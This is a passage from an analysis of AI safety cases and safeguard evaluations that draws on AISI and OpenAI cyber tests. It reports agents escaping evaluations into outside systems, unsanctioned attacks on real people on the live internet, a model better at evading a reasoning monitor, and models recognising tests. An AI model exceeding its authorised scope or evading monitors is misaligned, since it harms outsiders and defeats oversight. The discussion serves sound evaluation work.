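The comparison between models may not hold either, even though AISI tested them in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which the order was reversed. The test checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI designed it after some of its agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

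| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |

Both results could be accurate, because the tests measure different behaviour in different situations. Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations like those in OpenAI's test but not in AISI's. It may also have recognised one of the tests more easily than the other. A safety case that cited only OpenAI's test would give a very different impression from one that cited only AISI's. A developer should therefore choose its tests before seeing the results, just as it should set its target before testing.

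### When a test errs in both directions

AISI's December 2026 test of a simulated company network is harder to classify, because some of its conditions made the models look more dangerous and others made them look less dangerous. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

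Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the test's limitations. They affect an estimate of real-world danger roughly as follows.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Too high for users of the public product |
| No security team, human or AI, was responding | Too high |
| A Windows protection was off for technical reasons | Too high |
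| A router error gave the models access to internal systems | Too high |
| Better scaffolding or a larger budget might have helped | Too low |
| No human was steering the model | Too low |

The test network, Zero Energy, could make the estimate too high or too low. It lacked the cloud services most organisations use, but it also lacked the old and neglected systems that make many real networks easier to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. The NCSC also warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

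More runs wouldn't resolve these doubts. If the 12 runs were independent, 12 successes give 95% confidence that the true success rate under the test conditions is at least 78%. The uncertainty about how the test conditions compare with the real world is much larger than this statistical uncertainty.

Even so, the result is strong evidence about the model's potential. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the result as the minimum the models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. The median cost was $168, well within the $1,000 budget that Goemans and colleagues give their "practitioner". This test could reasonably lead a developer to raise its target safeguard level.

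AISI's cyber test provides almost no evidence about the achieved safeguard level. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's response that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. That may well be true, but a safety case would need results from attacks on those safeguards.

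### Test environments that differ from the plan

In Zero Energy, a router error put the models in a better starting position than AISI had intended. Similar mistakes can affect containment, which is itself a safeguard.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet. In the three-level scheme, the target was presumably an environment that the models couldn't leave, and the achieved level was far below it. If closing the connection would have contained the models, the potential level was adequate and the remedy was to reconfigure the environment.

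A simple check before every run might have revealed the problem, such as trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment and cancelling the run if the attempt succeeds. A document describing the intended environment wouldn't have revealed it. The check would test the actual containment, though it could miss a connection that opens later.

AISI also had an incident that month, with a different cause. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

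This time the internet connection was deliberate. OpenAI explains that AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI intended to authorise attacks only on a simulated network. The instructions listed several systems as out of scope but didn't explicitly cover how the agents could and couldn't use the internet, so containing the attacks depended on the models recognising this limit and keeping to it.

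The incident is limited evidence about products on sale, because neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. But the incident is direct evidence about the safety of that kind of testing, because the tested configuration was the one in use.

The incident also shows that realistic elicitation can conflict with containment. Internet access makes a test more like a real attack, but gives the model a way to harm outsiders. AISI simulated everything in its September test of Astra, and kept the internet off in the Zero Energy test. Both choices were safer, but a model may recognise a full simulation more easily, and an agent without internet access can't use some of an attacker's tools. Developers will probably need several kinds of test, since no single one can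 be both completely safe and completely realistic.

### Why an achieved level expires

Even if a developer correctly finds that its live system meets the target, that finding can become out of date within months if the model, the settings or the attackers change.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Jailbreak tests of the older model would have been poor evidence about the newer one. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning, at least in some tests. An unchanged monitor can therefore become less effective when the model it monitors is updated.

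Safeguard settings can also differ between customers. TRT Haber reports that OpenAI requires an extra security review before it grants wider access to GPT-6.2 Astra. If customers who pass the review get looser safeguards, their configuration needs its own rating.

Attackers improve as well. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that had tested only with handwritten prompts would have had to test again. Attackers can also use other companies' models. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The "determined novice" in a developer's threat assessment might therefore be able to do this year what only a skilled individual could do last year.

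AISI estimated that, at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the time horizon of the strongest models on its narrow cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 5.9 in a year. These figures measure skill at cyber tasks rather than at defeating safeguards, so they don't show how quickly a rating expires, but they suggest that a yearly review would often be too late.

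Experts can also be wrong about how long a result will last. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

An achieved level should therefore have an expiry date, but certain events should end it sooner. The following is a proposed, incomplete list of those events.

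| Event | What may no longer hold | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model or a filter changes | Results for the old version | Attack the new version |
| A threshold, tool or access rule changes | The rating of that configuration | Retest the live system |
| Someone publishes a new attack method | Assumptions about attackers' methods | Try the method on the live system |
| A stronger open-weight model appears | Assumptions about attackers' skills | Review the target and give the red team the new model |

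Unlike the others, the last event can change the target as well as the achieved level. If more people can now carry out sophisticated attacks, a developer that was right to worry only about novices might have to worry about novices using expert methods.

### Checking the level from outside

A developer could respond to all these events by updating its safety case. Goemans and colleagues want developers to attach a policy for revising the case when the context changes, for example when new threats appear. Reviewers can check this policy before anything has gone wrong, and the post-release monitoring in the example from Clymer and colleagues could trigger some of the revisions.

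Lee and colleagues propose software to support this process. A "builder" would update the safety case after each round of design or testing and record which risks, controls and results belong together. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use a "validator" to check whether the evidence is authentic and whether the controls still work. A "registry" would store the approved versions so that others could trace the changes.

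Automatic updates to a safety case would help with a common failure, in which the case describes a system that no longer exists. But they could also make a weak argument look current. Software can replace an old test score with a new one, but a person still has to judge whether the test represents how people now use the model. An outside validator also has to see the live settings as well as the documents, because an authentic test report may describe a configuration that the developer no longer uses.

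Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, could close this gap if they had enough access. They could compare the live thresholds and permissions with those in the safety case at any time, and repeat a sample of attacks without warning. AISI has done related work by red-teaming the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. The main risk is that evaluators who depend on a company for access may become reluctant to criticise it. They would be more useful if they could choose their own tests and report failures without the company's permission.

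Illinois's audits, due from 2028, could provide a slower check. An audit is better suited to checking whether the developer kept its promises over a longer period than to finding out whether a filter works today, since the filter may change a week after the auditor leaves. An auditor could pick several past changes to the model or its safeguards and see whether the developer retested after each one, how long this took, and what it did when the achieved level fell below the target.

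To show that test results hold in deployment, the developer has to keep dated records of its settings alongside those results. Without them, an auditor could later confirm that a red team had failed to break a filter, but not that the developer ever deployed the same filter to customers.
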